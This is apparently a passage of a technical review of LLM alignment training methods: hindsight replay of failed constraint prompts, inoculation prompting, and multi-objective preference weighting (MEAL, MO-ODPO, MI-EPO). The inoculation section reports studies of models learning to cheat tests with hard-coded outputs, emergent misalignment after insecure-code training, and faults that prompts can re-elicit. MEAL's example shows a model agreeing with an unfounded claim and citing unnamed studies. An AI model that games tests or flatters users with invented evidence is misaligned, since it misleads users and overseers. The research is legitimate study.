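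Two rewards are common for prompts with several constraints. One is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so a weak model almost always gets 0. The other is the share of constraints met, which is less sparse but can give the same score to responses that fail different constraints.

#### A worked example

Take an invented prompt: explain why the sky is blue, in exactly three bullet points, in under 50 words, without the word "light". The model writes six responses, the number in the published experiments. Two meet all three constraints and earn a reward of 1. The other four earn 0:

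| Failed response | Constraints met | Entropy | Score at the start | Score after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | bullets, length | 20 | 21.3 | 44.9 |
| Q | bullets, length | 18 | 19.3 | 42.9 |
| R | bullets | 26 | 26.7 | 38.5 |
| S | none | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

HiR replays two of the failures, choosing those with the highest value of

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda F_{\text{int}}(y)$$

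Here $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of constraints met, and $F_{\text{div}}$ is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, summed over the whole response. Entropy is high when many continuations were plausible. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 2 and grows by 5% at each training step. Early in training, HiR replays R and S, the responses with the highest total entropy. By step 60, $\lambda$ is about 37, and HiR replays P and Q instead because they came closest to the original request. Since the formula sums entropy instead of averaging it, it also favours longer responses early on.

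The next step deletes the unmet constraints. P's new prompt omits the constraint about the word "light" but still requires an explanation in three bullet points and under 50 words. P meets all the remaining constraints, so its reward is 1. The original copy of P stays in the training data with its reward of 0.

S shows a weakness of the rule. Its new prompt is just the request to explain why the sky is blue, with no constraints to meet, so the response automatically earns a reward of 1 regardless of how good the explanation is.

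#### The objective and its importance ratio

HiR trains on the six original responses and the two replayed ones with a clipped objective like that of PPO. For the $k$ replayed responses, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho'_{t}A'_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho'_{t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A'_i\big), \qquad \rho'_{t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

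The advantage $A'_i$ is computed from the rewards and is positive for a replayed success. $y_t$ is the word or piece of a word at position $t$, and $|y_i|$ is the response's length. The original responses have a matching term, averaged over all $m$ of them. With $m = 6$ and $k = 2$, each replayed response has three times the weight of an original one.

The importance ratio $\rho'_t$ corrects for data that the policy in training didn't generate. Its numerator uses the rewritten prompt $q'$, but its denominator keeps the original prompt $q$ because the old model wrote the response to $q$. Using $q'$ in both places would treat P as if the model had written it for the easier request.

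With the correct denominator, words that the rewritten prompt makes much more likely can contribute no gradient to the replayed term, because clipping removes it when the advantage is positive. Suppose the model gave the word "light" a probability of 0.2 at some point in P, when the prompt banned it, and would give it 0.5 under the new prompt. The ratio is 2.5 before any update, which is already above a typical upper limit of 1.2. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that HiR clipped more words than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it learned faster. They report that the clipped words in their examples were mostly connecting words with little content.

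#### Preferences between instructions

Each replayed response now pulls in two directions: the model should give P more often under the rewritten prompt and less often under the original. The paper expresses this as preference learning of two kinds. Leaving out the averages, the objective has the form

$$\underbrace{\alpha_1 \pi_\theta(y^w \mid q) - \beta_1 \pi_\theta(y^l \mid q)}_{\text{between responses}} + \underbrace{\alpha_2 \pi_\theta(y^r \mid q') - \beta_2 \pi_\theta(y^r \mid q)}_{\text{between instructions}}$$

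where $y^w$ is a successful response, $y^l$ a failed one and $y^r$ a replayed one, and the coefficients are positive. The left half compares two responses to one prompt, as DPO does. The right half compares two prompts for one response, much as Xie and colleagues contrast one response under two weightings. For P, the two prompts differ only in the ban on "light", so the comparison points to the constraint that P broke. A reward of two-thirds would not.

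The derivation leaves out clipping and keeps a factor of $\pi_\theta$ that should cancel when the average moves from the old policy to the new one. The formula is therefore reliable for the direction of each push but not for its size.

#### Results

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three small models on about 17,000 prompts, each with at least five constraints, and tested them on seven benchmarks. The scores below show how often a response met every constraint in its prompt, averaged across the seven benchmarks.

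| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Reward for meeting every constraint | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Reward for the share met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Replay of randomly chosen responses | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| HiR | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

Replaying randomly chosen responses accounts for at least half of HiR's lead over the better of the two ordinary rewards, and the selection formula adds the rest. The formula worked best with a starting $\lambda$ of about 2 and did clearly worse only at very small or very large values.

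HiR beat every other training method on 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, including DPO and supervised training on responses from GPT-5. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on FollowBench, where DPO scored 66.7 and HiR 65.1. The largest gain, from 35.8 to 84.9 for the Llama model, came on MulDimIF, a benchmark whose authors also supplied some of the training prompts. Gains were smaller, at 6.6 to 10.6 points, on IFBench, which tests constraint types meant to be new to the model. The same judge model graded the soft constraints in training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. On three reasoning benchmarks outside the training domain, scores rose or fell by at most 2.8 points.

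The evidence on compute savings is weaker. All the experiments ran on eight A100 GPUs, and the training curves show HiR ahead after the same number of prompts, but the paper doesn't report GPU-hours. Part of any saving presumably comes from generating six responses per prompt and reusing two, while the ordinary methods generate eight.

### Why rewritten prompts are easier than real ones

Deleting the constraints that a model missed leaves the ones it can already meet. Suppose that, in the sky example, the model independently gets the bullets right 90% of the time, gets the length right 80% of the time and avoids the banned word 10% of the time. It then meets all three constraints in 7.2% of its responses. Among the failures, 89% have the right bullets, 78% have the right length and only 3% avoid the banned word. If HiR replayed failures at random, only about one rewritten prompt in 33 would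 contain the ban, though every real prompt does, and none would contain all three constraints.

The replayed successes therefore mostly teach the model to do what it already does well. The importance ratio does not correct this, because it adjusts for how likely the response was under each prompt but not for how often users would send such a prompt. HiR reduces the problem by keeping all the original prompts in the data and by favouring near misses as training goes on. But favouring near misses helps less than it could, because P and Q are near misses that both fail the hardest constraint. To learn that constraint, the model still depends on its rare complete successes and on the penalty for the original copies of P and Q.

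The responses may also be unusual. A model trying to avoid the word "light" may write awkward sentences even when it fails, and replay then labels those sentences as a good answer to a request without that ban.

Errors by the judge also matter more after rewriting. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response with one wrongly passed constraint is rewarded only if it also passes all the others. Under HiR, the wrongly passed constraint stays in the rewritten prompt and the response always gets a reward of 1, so the model trains on a violation as an example of compliance. The agent in HIGhER tolerated a good deal of such noise, but the errors were random, whereas a judge model may repeat the same mistake.

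All seven benchmarks use ordinary, unrewritten prompts, so the gains from HiR show that the bias did not cancel the benefit, but not how much better the model would have done with a more realistic mix of prompts.

### When the rewritten prompt asks for the fault

If a response contains a fault, a trainer can also add a request for that fault to the prompt, which makes the response correct by definition. Two groups found in October 2025 that training on such pairs makes the model less likely to misbehave, and both call the technique inoculation prompting.

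In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that cheat. Each solution passes the one test in the prompt by returning a fixed value and fails on other inputs. The model learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the training with the same solutions but added an instruction to every prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without the instruction, this second model cheated less than the first and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, even though it had trained only on cheating solutions. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

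They found similar benefits in three other settings: restaurant reviews that had high ratings whenever they mentioned ambiance, math answers that always agreed with the user, and persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that the technique can separate two traits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

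They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general and not the code.

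#### Why requesting a fault can suppress it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the fault less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The loss function could explain this. In supervised training, the push on the score of the correct next word is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05 after a plain prompt, the push is proportional to 0.95. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.8, the push is proportional to only 0.2. The instruction does not make capital letters more likely, so the push toward them stays large.

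This explanation implies that an instruction should work better if it brings out the fault before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this and found correlations between the two of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, so the measure could not predict which would work, although some still worked as inoculations. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that instructions to give harmful advice often failed to elicit it, possibly because the model refused.

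The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In the mathematics setting, telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution were right was much less effective than telling it to "behave" that way. In preliminary experiments on the programming and Reddit data, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training.

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues describe how the same rewriting would work in reinforcement learning, where a response sampled under the normal prompt would be used for training under the altered one. They cite Azarbal and colleagues' work on recontextualization, also from October 2025, as a version of this for online training. Training under the altered prompt resembles HiR's replay, except that HiR also makes the failed response less likely under the original prompt.

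#### What stays in the model

A model can still show the fault after inoculation. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined more willing to misbehave when prompted to. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated more on request and also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to programming. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though no training example had used it.

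Later work suggests that a cue doesn't have to match the one used in training closely. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for "quarantine" to mark unsafe training examples. On test questions similar to the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue, 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine, and 0.43 with one that mentioned a simulation. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often raised the score. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, a prompt was more likely to bring a fault back if it put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompts had produced. Similarity of internal state predicted the fault's return better than similarity of wording did, but this correlation doesn't establish that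 the internal state causes the return.

One response is to inoculate more selectively. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or explicit negations of the instruction, so that the model practices behaving well under prompts that only resemble the inoculation instruction.

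With preference weights, what the model learns depends on whether the label indicates that the response is poor. Relabelling D with a helpfulness weight of 0.44 presents a poor answer as what an ordinary user wanted, with nothing in the prompt to explain its quality. Low target scores explain the poor quality, as an inoculating instruction does.

Dangerous responses are harder to reuse this way. Labelling one with a weight of 100% on helpfulness, or with a very low harmlessness score, might keep it from affecting the model's behaviour at other settings. But inoculation relies on leaving out the training instruction when the model is in use, while a preference-conditioned policy lets users choose their own weights or scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could set harmful targets in the prompt, and say that all methods of this kind need additional checks and filters.

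## Fitting the preference weights to the model's responses

A trainer can choose preference weights that suit what the model tends to write, instead of rewriting a prompt after a response fails to match it. In MEAL (Meta-Aligner), Xu and colleagues do this with a small network that proposes weights for each prompt. The language model responds under those weights, and the scores of its responses help train the network.

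The name is easily confused with *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older and quite different system. *MetaAligner* trains a separate model to rewrite another model's answers to meet objectives described in words. It takes no numerical weights for those objectives and leaves the original model unchanged.

MEAL more closely resembles earlier work by the same group. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict weights from the prompt. The target weights for each prompt came from scoring responses that people had preferred and applying a softmax to the scores. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a small network to adjust, during training, how much to rely on stored preference pairs and when to generate new ones. MEAL similarly keeps updating its weight network while the language model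 trains. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the weights during training, but bases the changes on hypervolume or gradients.

### How the weights reach the model

The weight network $f_\psi$ consists of a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns the prompt into a vector, and a few further layers that turn the vector into weights $w = f_\psi(x)$. Another small network, $g_\phi$, converts the weights into a vector the size of the language model's final hidden state, from which the model computes its next-word probabilities. MEAL adds this vector to the hidden state:

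$$h = h_{\text{base}} + g_\phi(w), \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}, w) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the output layer. Because that layer is linear, the equations imply a strict limit on what the weights can do:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<j}, w) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<j})\, \exp\big(s_v(w)\big), \qquad s(w) = W g_\phi(w)$$

For any given weights, each word $v$ has one fixed multiplier, whatever the prompt and wherever the word falls in the response. Suppose a high weight on harmlessness multiplies the odds of "sorry" by five. The word's probability then rises from 0.2 to 0.56 in a context where the base model already found it fairly likely, but only from 0.001 to 0.005 where the base model found it very unlikely. Refusals can therefore become common after risky requests and stay rare elsewhere, but only if the base model already gives words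 like "sorry" a higher probability after risky requests.

For summarisation, Xu and colleagues froze the whole language model and trained only $g_\phi$. For the assistant task, they also trained the output layer in a preliminary phase, then froze it. In later iterations, training the language model therefore updates only $g_\phi$.

### One iteration

1. The network proposes weights $w = f_\psi(x)$ for each prompt.
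2. The model writes a response $y$ under those weights.
3. The reward models score the responses, and MEAL keeps the top 70%.
4. A softmax of each response's scores gives its reference weights:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp(r_k(x,y)/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp(r_l(x,y)/\tau)}$$

5. With the network fixed, the model learns to imitate the kept responses by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log \pi_\theta\big(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x, f_\psi(x)\big)\Big]$$

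6. With the model fixed, the network takes a step that combines two gradients:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\Big(\nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}} + \lambda\, \nabla_\psi\, \text{KL}\big(\tilde{w} \,\|\, f_\psi(x)\big)\Big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the proposed weights are from the reference weights. Xu and colleagues set both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5 and ran two iterations.

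They do not specify how they reduce a reward vector to the single score used for the 70% cut, and the method can affect which responses are kept. Take the four invented responses again, with helpfulness first: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.7), C (0.3, 0.8) and D (0.4, 0.5). Suppose all four answer the same prompt, the network has proposed a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and the filter keeps three. Ranking by weighted sum drops C, the off-target response, while ranking by the plain sum of the scores drops D, the poor one.

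### What each gradient rewards

The model's own update trains it to imitate the kept responses. The update weights these responses equally, whatever their scores, and does not push the model away from the rejected ones.

The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}$ pushes the network toward weights that make the kept responses more probable. Xu and colleagues describe these as preferences that are "easy" for the current model to interpret. This resembles the label from inverse reinforcement learning, which is also based on the weights that best explain a response. MEAL measures the fit using the model it is training instead of an ideal one, and it does not need a separate estimate of the normaliser because a language model's probabilities already sum to one.

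However, the responses came from the model under the weights that this gradient is adjusting. Suppose the model writes A 80% of the time at the proposed weights and C the other 20%. Each A pulls the weights towards helpfulness, and each C pulls them towards harmlessness. C pulls four times as hard because it was less probable, but A occurs four times as often, so the pulls cancel. The same is true of any set of responses:

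$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x,w)\, \nabla_w \log \pi(y \mid x,w) = \nabla_w \sum_y \pi(y \mid x,w) = \nabla_w 1 = 0$$

In MEAL the cancellation is only approximate, because its sampling settings favour likelier words and the model changes slightly before the network does. Most of the remaining average gradient should come from the filter. When only the kept responses count, the gradient on average moves the weights towards values that would let more responses pass. An off-target response therefore has a lasting effect through this gradient only to the extent that the filter treats it differently from other responses.

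The KL term uses the achieved trade-off directly. For a given prompt, it is smallest when the network outputs the average of the reference weights. With $\tau = 0.5$, the reference weight on helpfulness is 0.80 for A and 0.27 for C. If A and C are equally common, the KL term pushes the network's weight on helpfulness towards 0.54. At that weight, B is a better response than A or C.

### Results on summaries and assistant answers

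Xu and colleagues followed the test procedure that Yang and colleagues had used for Rewards-in-Context. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Reddit Summary, a set of 14,900 posts with summaries, and Qwen3-4B on Helpful Assistant, which has 160,000 prompts with responses. For Reddit Summary, two reward models, "summary" and "deberta", predict human preferences, and a third measures faithfulness to the post. For Helpful Assistant, the reward models score harmlessness, helpfulness and humour.

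For each task, they ran the trained model on 2,000 test prompts under a range of weights and plotted the average scores. They did not use the weight network to set these test weights, so it could affect the results only through the training it had guided.

They compared MEAL with four baselines:

- separate PPO models for fixed weights, which they ran for only some settings because of the cost;
- Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters;
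- Rewards-in-Context;
- PARM, in which a reward model that takes the weights as input guides a frozen language model word by word.

MEAL did best on the assistant task. Its curve was the outermost for harmlessness against helpfulness and for helpfulness against humour. For harmlessness against humour, Rewards-in-Context scored very high at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but its curve then turned inwards. At the end of the curve, it matched MEAL on harmlessness but scored much lower on humour.

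The summarisation results were closer. MEAL scored slightly higher than Rewarded Soups on one human-preference score, "deberta", and slightly lower on the other, "summary". Rewards-in-Context reached higher faithfulness at one end of its curve, but its "deberta" score was much lower there.

MEAL has the practical advantage of needing only one training run, while Rewarded Soups needs one per objective, although Xu and colleagues don't report GPU-hours. They also report the comparisons as curves, without the hypervolumes and average weighted sums that *PARM* (2025) includes, so the size of the leads is hard to judge. The order of the baselines is also unsettled. Rewarded Soups comes closer to MEAL than Rewards-in-Context does in most of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, but Rewards-in-Context outperforms Rewarded Soups in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

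### Why weights taken from scores did worse than random ones

Xu and colleagues then varied the source of the weights used during the iterations. Weights from MEAL's network worked best, followed by random weights, and then by weights calculated directly from the reward scores.

They take this as evidence against "static preference representations". But random weights, which do not adapt to the model either, beat the weights derived from scores. The result is more specifically evidence against deriving weights from a reward vector. That is awkward for the paper's main argument, because the paper itself uses a softmax of the scores to measure the trade-off a response achieved. If that measure captured the valuable information in off-target responses, using it directly should have helped.

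This is probably partly because normalised scores are not weights. Even with $\tau = 0.5$, C's reference weight of 0.27 falls just outside the range where C is the best response, and D gets the same 0.45 as B.

The spread of the labels may also matter. A softmax of finite scores never puts all the weight on one objective, and it gives nearly equal weights when a response's scores are close together. Random weights can fall anywhere in the range. A model trained mostly on middling weights gets little training at the extremes, which the test also covers.

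Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They attached descriptions of preferred features, such as conciseness or a certain tone, to each training prompt. With randomly chosen features, their model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, was 11.58%. Using a classifier to predict the features from the prompt raised this to 12.52% but lowered the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 6.76 to 6.45. Adjusting the predictions so that each feature was as common as in the original human data raised the two scores to 15.24% and 6.88. Predicting features for each prompt helped much less than also matching their overall frequencies to the human data.

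Xu and colleagues do not say which responses they scored to compute the score-based weights, and the ablation's implications for relabelling depend on this. The model needs weights before it can write, so the scores must have come either from responses already in the dataset or from new responses that they then relabelled. Only the second procedure is relabelling in hindsight. The model had presumably tried to meet the random weights, so those weights were still related to its responses. If they used the second procedure, the ablation suggests that replacing a requested weight with a softmax of the scores can do harm. It does not rule out better rules, such as finding the weights at which a response beats others to the same prompt.

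*Preference Orchestrator* seems to suggest the opposite, since its network learned from softmax labels and still did well. At equal weights on Reddit Summary, Liu and colleagues' method scored 1.46 for summary quality and −0.19 for faithfulness, while Rewards-in-Context with random targets scored 1.35 and −0.21. But their labels came from responses that people had chosen, which removes many poor ones, and the network could only learn what was typical for a prompt. Their model also received weights in its prompt where Rewards-in-Context receives scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of weights. They also offer a theorem, but it gives only lower bounds on each method's shortfall, and the shortfall need not shrink to zero when its lower bound does.

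MEAL's tests of its settings suggest that its network may reach much the same result. Changing $\lambda$ hardly moved the curves, but a $\tau$ of 0.5 clearly beat 0.2 and 1 on the trade-off between summary quality and faithfulness. This is odd because in the published equations $\tau$ acts only through the KL term, which $\lambda$ controls. One possible explanation is that the other gradient largely cancels, so any positive $\lambda$ draws the network towards the same average of softmax labels, and $\tau$ determines where that average lies. Alternatively, $\tau$ may affect the results through the preliminary training, with the network changing little during two iterations at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

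### What MEAL does with an off-target response

Suppose again that the network proposes a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and the model writes C. If the filter uses the weighted sum, C is likely to fail. If the filter uses the plain sum, C may pass, and the model then learns to imitate C at 0.8, even though C doesn't fit that weight. MEAL doesn't train the model to write C at a weight below 0.25, where C is the best response, in either case. It uses the trade-off that C achieved only to nudge the network's next proposal for similar prompts.

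The network cannot store much of that information because its only input is the prompt. If the model writes A and C for the same prompt, the network gives both the same weights, even though one response suits users who want help and the other suits users who want caution. Xu and colleagues count Rewards-in-Context among the methods with static targets, but it preserves more of the difference because it labels every response with its own scores.

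The experiments do not fill this gap, because none of them compares keeping off-target responses with discarding them, and the ablation changes the source of the weights for all responses at once. MEAL does show that a learned choice of training weights can beat a random one, and that the additional iterations improve on the preliminary training alone. It also shows that changing the weights can change the answers of a nearly frozen model. When asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful, the model agreed and cited unnamed studies if all the weight was on helpfulness, but said it lacked the evidence if the weights were equal. These results are useful for steering a model without retraining most of it, but they could all hold even if off-target responses had no special value.

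### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would start from one pool of responses, with several per prompt, written under randomly chosen weights. After removing dominated responses like D, a trainer could train copies of one model on different versions of the pool:

| Version | Treatment of off-target responses |
|---|---|
| Discard | Replace them with the same number of extra on-target responses |
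| Keep | Leave the requested weights in place |
| Relabel | Attach weights at which each response is the best available for its prompt |
| Shuffle | Attach the same new weights, but to the wrong responses |

If relabelling beat discarding, off-target responses would be worth more than an equal number of ordinary ones. The trainer should also count the compute needed to generate the extra responses, since reuse might be worthwhile just because it avoids using that compute. Relabelling changes both the mix of weights and how well the weights match the responses, and shuffling controls for the mix. Lee and colleagues found that the mix alone can have a large effect. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated on balanced weights gave the best Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

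Their evaluation is also a good model for the measurements. They repeated training with five random seeds and reported each method's performance on the preference weights where it did worst. They also rescored the finished responses with reward models that had not been used in training. Rewards-in-Context, which MEAL uses as its baseline, collapsed under these new reward models, although it had looked sound under the original ones. Xu and colleagues describe no such check for MEAL, which uses its reward models to filter its training data.

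The test should measure the quality of the front and, separately, how closely the model follows the weights. For the second, He and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the outcomes are in exactly the same order as the requested weights. For humour against helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups (6.69 against 6.10) but a lower tau (0.78 against 1.00). This agrees with the erratic curves that Xu and colleagues saw, and it means relabelling could widen a model's front while making the model worse at giving users the balance they asked for.

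## Building preference pairs from stored responses

MEAL does not reuse off-target responses such as C. Pairing C with another stored response can show how good it is by comparison, because the pair's label records which of the two is better at the weights in the prompt. Assigning new weights to C alone would not show whether it is any good.

Suppose a trainer has stored two responses to the same prompt with their reward vectors. Let $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_s$ be the first response's lead in helpfulness and harmlessness, which are negative if it trails. At a helpfulness weight of $w$, its lead in weighted score is

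$$w\,\Delta_h + (1-w)\,\Delta_s$$

If the weighted score difference is positive, the first response is chosen ($y^+$) and the second is rejected ($y^-$). When the two objectives favor different responses, the label flips at the weight where this difference is zero. Response A leads B by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.5 on harmlessness, so the label flips at a helpfulness weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. To reuse the pair at new weights, the trainer writes them into the prompt, recomputes the label and applies the DPO loss, without needing new responses or scores.

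The four example responses form six pairs:

| Pair | Lead in helpfulness | Lead in harmlessness | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3 | −0.5 | A above 0.625, B below |
| A, C | 0.6 | −0.6 | A above 0.5, C below |
| A, D | 0.5 | −0.3 | A above 0.375, D below |
| B, C | 0.3 | −0.1 | B above 0.25, C below |
| B, D | 0.2 | 0.2 | B at every weight |
| C, D | −0.1 | 0.3 | D above 0.75, C below |

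At eleven evenly spaced weights, these pairs give 65 training examples and one tie. The examples contain much less information than 65 separate comparisons, since one threshold determines all eleven labels for A and B. The pair of B and D does teach the model that D is poor, but the labels are only relative. At weights above 0.75, D is preferred to C, even though A is far better than either.

A pair's label changes with the objective weights only if the objectives disagree about which response is better. Some methods discard these conflicting pairs as noise. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, using a method that chooses which pairs to label and on which objective. Excluding conflicting pairs while keeping the number of labels the same lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three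 models and three datasets. When they were included, conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of those selected on a dataset with helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and 58–80% on one with five objectives. These shares are probably higher than in a random sample, because the method favours pairs whose labels would change the model most. The models did not take weights as input, so the experiment shows that conflicting pairs are useful in general, but not that relabelling them for different weights is useful.

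### Online pairs in MO-ODPO

Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), from Gupta and colleagues, produces scored pairs that a trainer could relabel. At each step, the current model writes two responses under random objective weights, and the DPO update favours the one with the higher weighted sum of scores.

MO-ODPO trains on each preference pair once, under the weights that produced it, and has no replay buffer. A second pass through the prompts generates new responses.

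To reuse a pair, a trainer would only need to save it with its reward vectors, then relabel it and repeat the update later with other weights. This could save a lot of time. Gupta and colleagues report about 5.2 hours for an epoch of MO-ODPO and 0.8 hours for an epoch of supervised fine-tuning, which generates no responses. A DPO update takes longer than a supervised one because it processes two responses and needs a reference model, but generation and scoring probably account for most of the difference. Gupta and colleagues also found that leaving the weights out of the reference model's prompt did not change their results. A trainer could therefore compute each response's reference probability once and use it at every weighting.

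Even without reuse, MO-ODPO did well. Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to balance helpfulness with harmlessness, and summary quality with factual consistency. On both tasks, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a reinforcement learning method that also put the objective weights in the prompt. Models made by averaging the parameters of separate online DPO models scored higher on individual objectives but gave worse trade-offs between them. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3–15% higher than the baselines'. MO-ODPO also roughly matched five online DPO models, each trained for fixed objective weights, which together used 2.5 times as much compute.

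Some of MO-ODPO's lead came from longer responses. With a length penalty, it still had the best fronts, but by much smaller margins. Each result comes from a single training run. The distribution of training weights also affected the results. On the helpfulness task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summarisation task, drawing mostly balanced weights made the responses cluster around one trade-off.

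### Two ways to label a conflicting pair

MO-ODPO adds up the scores before it compares the responses. MI-EPO, Xie and colleagues' method, instead compares them on each objective separately, computes a DPO loss for each comparison, and adds up the losses using the preference weights. The two rules agree when one response is better on every objective, but they can give opposite results for A and B.

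Write $m$ for the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x, w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x, w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B \mid x, w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x, w)}$$

A positive $m$ means that A has become more likely relative to B than it was in the reference model. Helpfulness favours A and harmlessness favours B, so the weighted sum of losses is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -w \log \sigma(m) - (1-w) \log \sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = \sigma(m) - w$$

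The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = w$, which gives $m = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$. So $m$ is positive whenever $w$ is above 0.5, regardless of how far apart the scores are. Weighted reward favours A only when $w$ is above 0.625.

| Helpfulness weight | A's lead in weighted reward | Chosen by weighted reward | Best margin for the weighted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.26 | B | −0.85 |
| 0.55 | −0.06 | B | 0.20 |
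| 0.70 | 0.06 | A | 0.85 |

At 0.55, the weighted losses train the model towards A, although B has the higher weighted reward. With more objectives, the best margin depends on the total weight of the objectives that favour A, so two objectives that slightly favour A can outweigh a third that strongly favours B.

A different weakness of the weighted-reward rule is that it gives the model no target for how strongly to prefer one response. Its loss pushes the margin down without limit at a weight of 0.62 and up without limit at 0.63. The weighted losses have a finite target that changes smoothly with $w$.

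A soft label can combine the advantages of both. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on whose preferences to collect, uses the same form of DPO loss but replaces the weight $w$ with $q$, the probability that the first response is preferred. If a trainer sets $q = \sigma(0.8w - 0.5)$ for A and B, the best margin is $0.8w - 0.5$, which is A's lead in weighted reward and also the margin of the ideal policy in the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues. The label flips at $w = 0.625$ and becomes stronger as $w$ moves away from that value.

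The weighted losses are still useful when a trainer has separate human judgements for each objective but no scores. They are also less sensitive to arbitrary score scales. Doubling every harmlessness score changes the weight at which the preferred response switches under weighted reward, but under the weighted losses that weight stays at 0.5.

Some trade-offs cannot be reached with either weighted reward or its soft-label version. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on two toy problems where prompts and actions were numbers between 0 and 1 and the true Pareto front was known. Training on weighted-reward labels missed large parts of the front, as did training only on pairs where the objectives agreed. In one problem, the weighted sum for a given prompt is always highest at an action of 0 or 1, although every action in between is also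 Pareto-optimal, so relabelling pairs with more weights would not make an intermediate action score highest.

### Contrasting two weightings for one response

DPO compares two responses under one set of objective weights, and MI-EPO also compares two sets of weights for the same response. Xie and colleagues designed MI-EPO after finding that MO-ODPO's rewards varied widely under the same weights and overlapped across different weights.

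Conditional reward dispersion measures the variation in rewards. It is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the reward vectors at given objective weights, averaged over the weights tested. A larger value means more widely scattered rewards. Some scatter is natural, because an ordinary question and a dangerous request should not get the same scores even at the same weights. Overlap across weights is also expected when the objectives don't conflict for a prompt. High dispersion and overlap are therefore only partial evidence that a model's responses don't depend on the objective weights.

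For each prompt, MI-EPO draws two sets of weights independently, $w^+$ and $w^-$. The model writes two responses under $w^+$ and trains on them with the weighted DPO losses. MI-EPO then adds a second loss for each response $y$:

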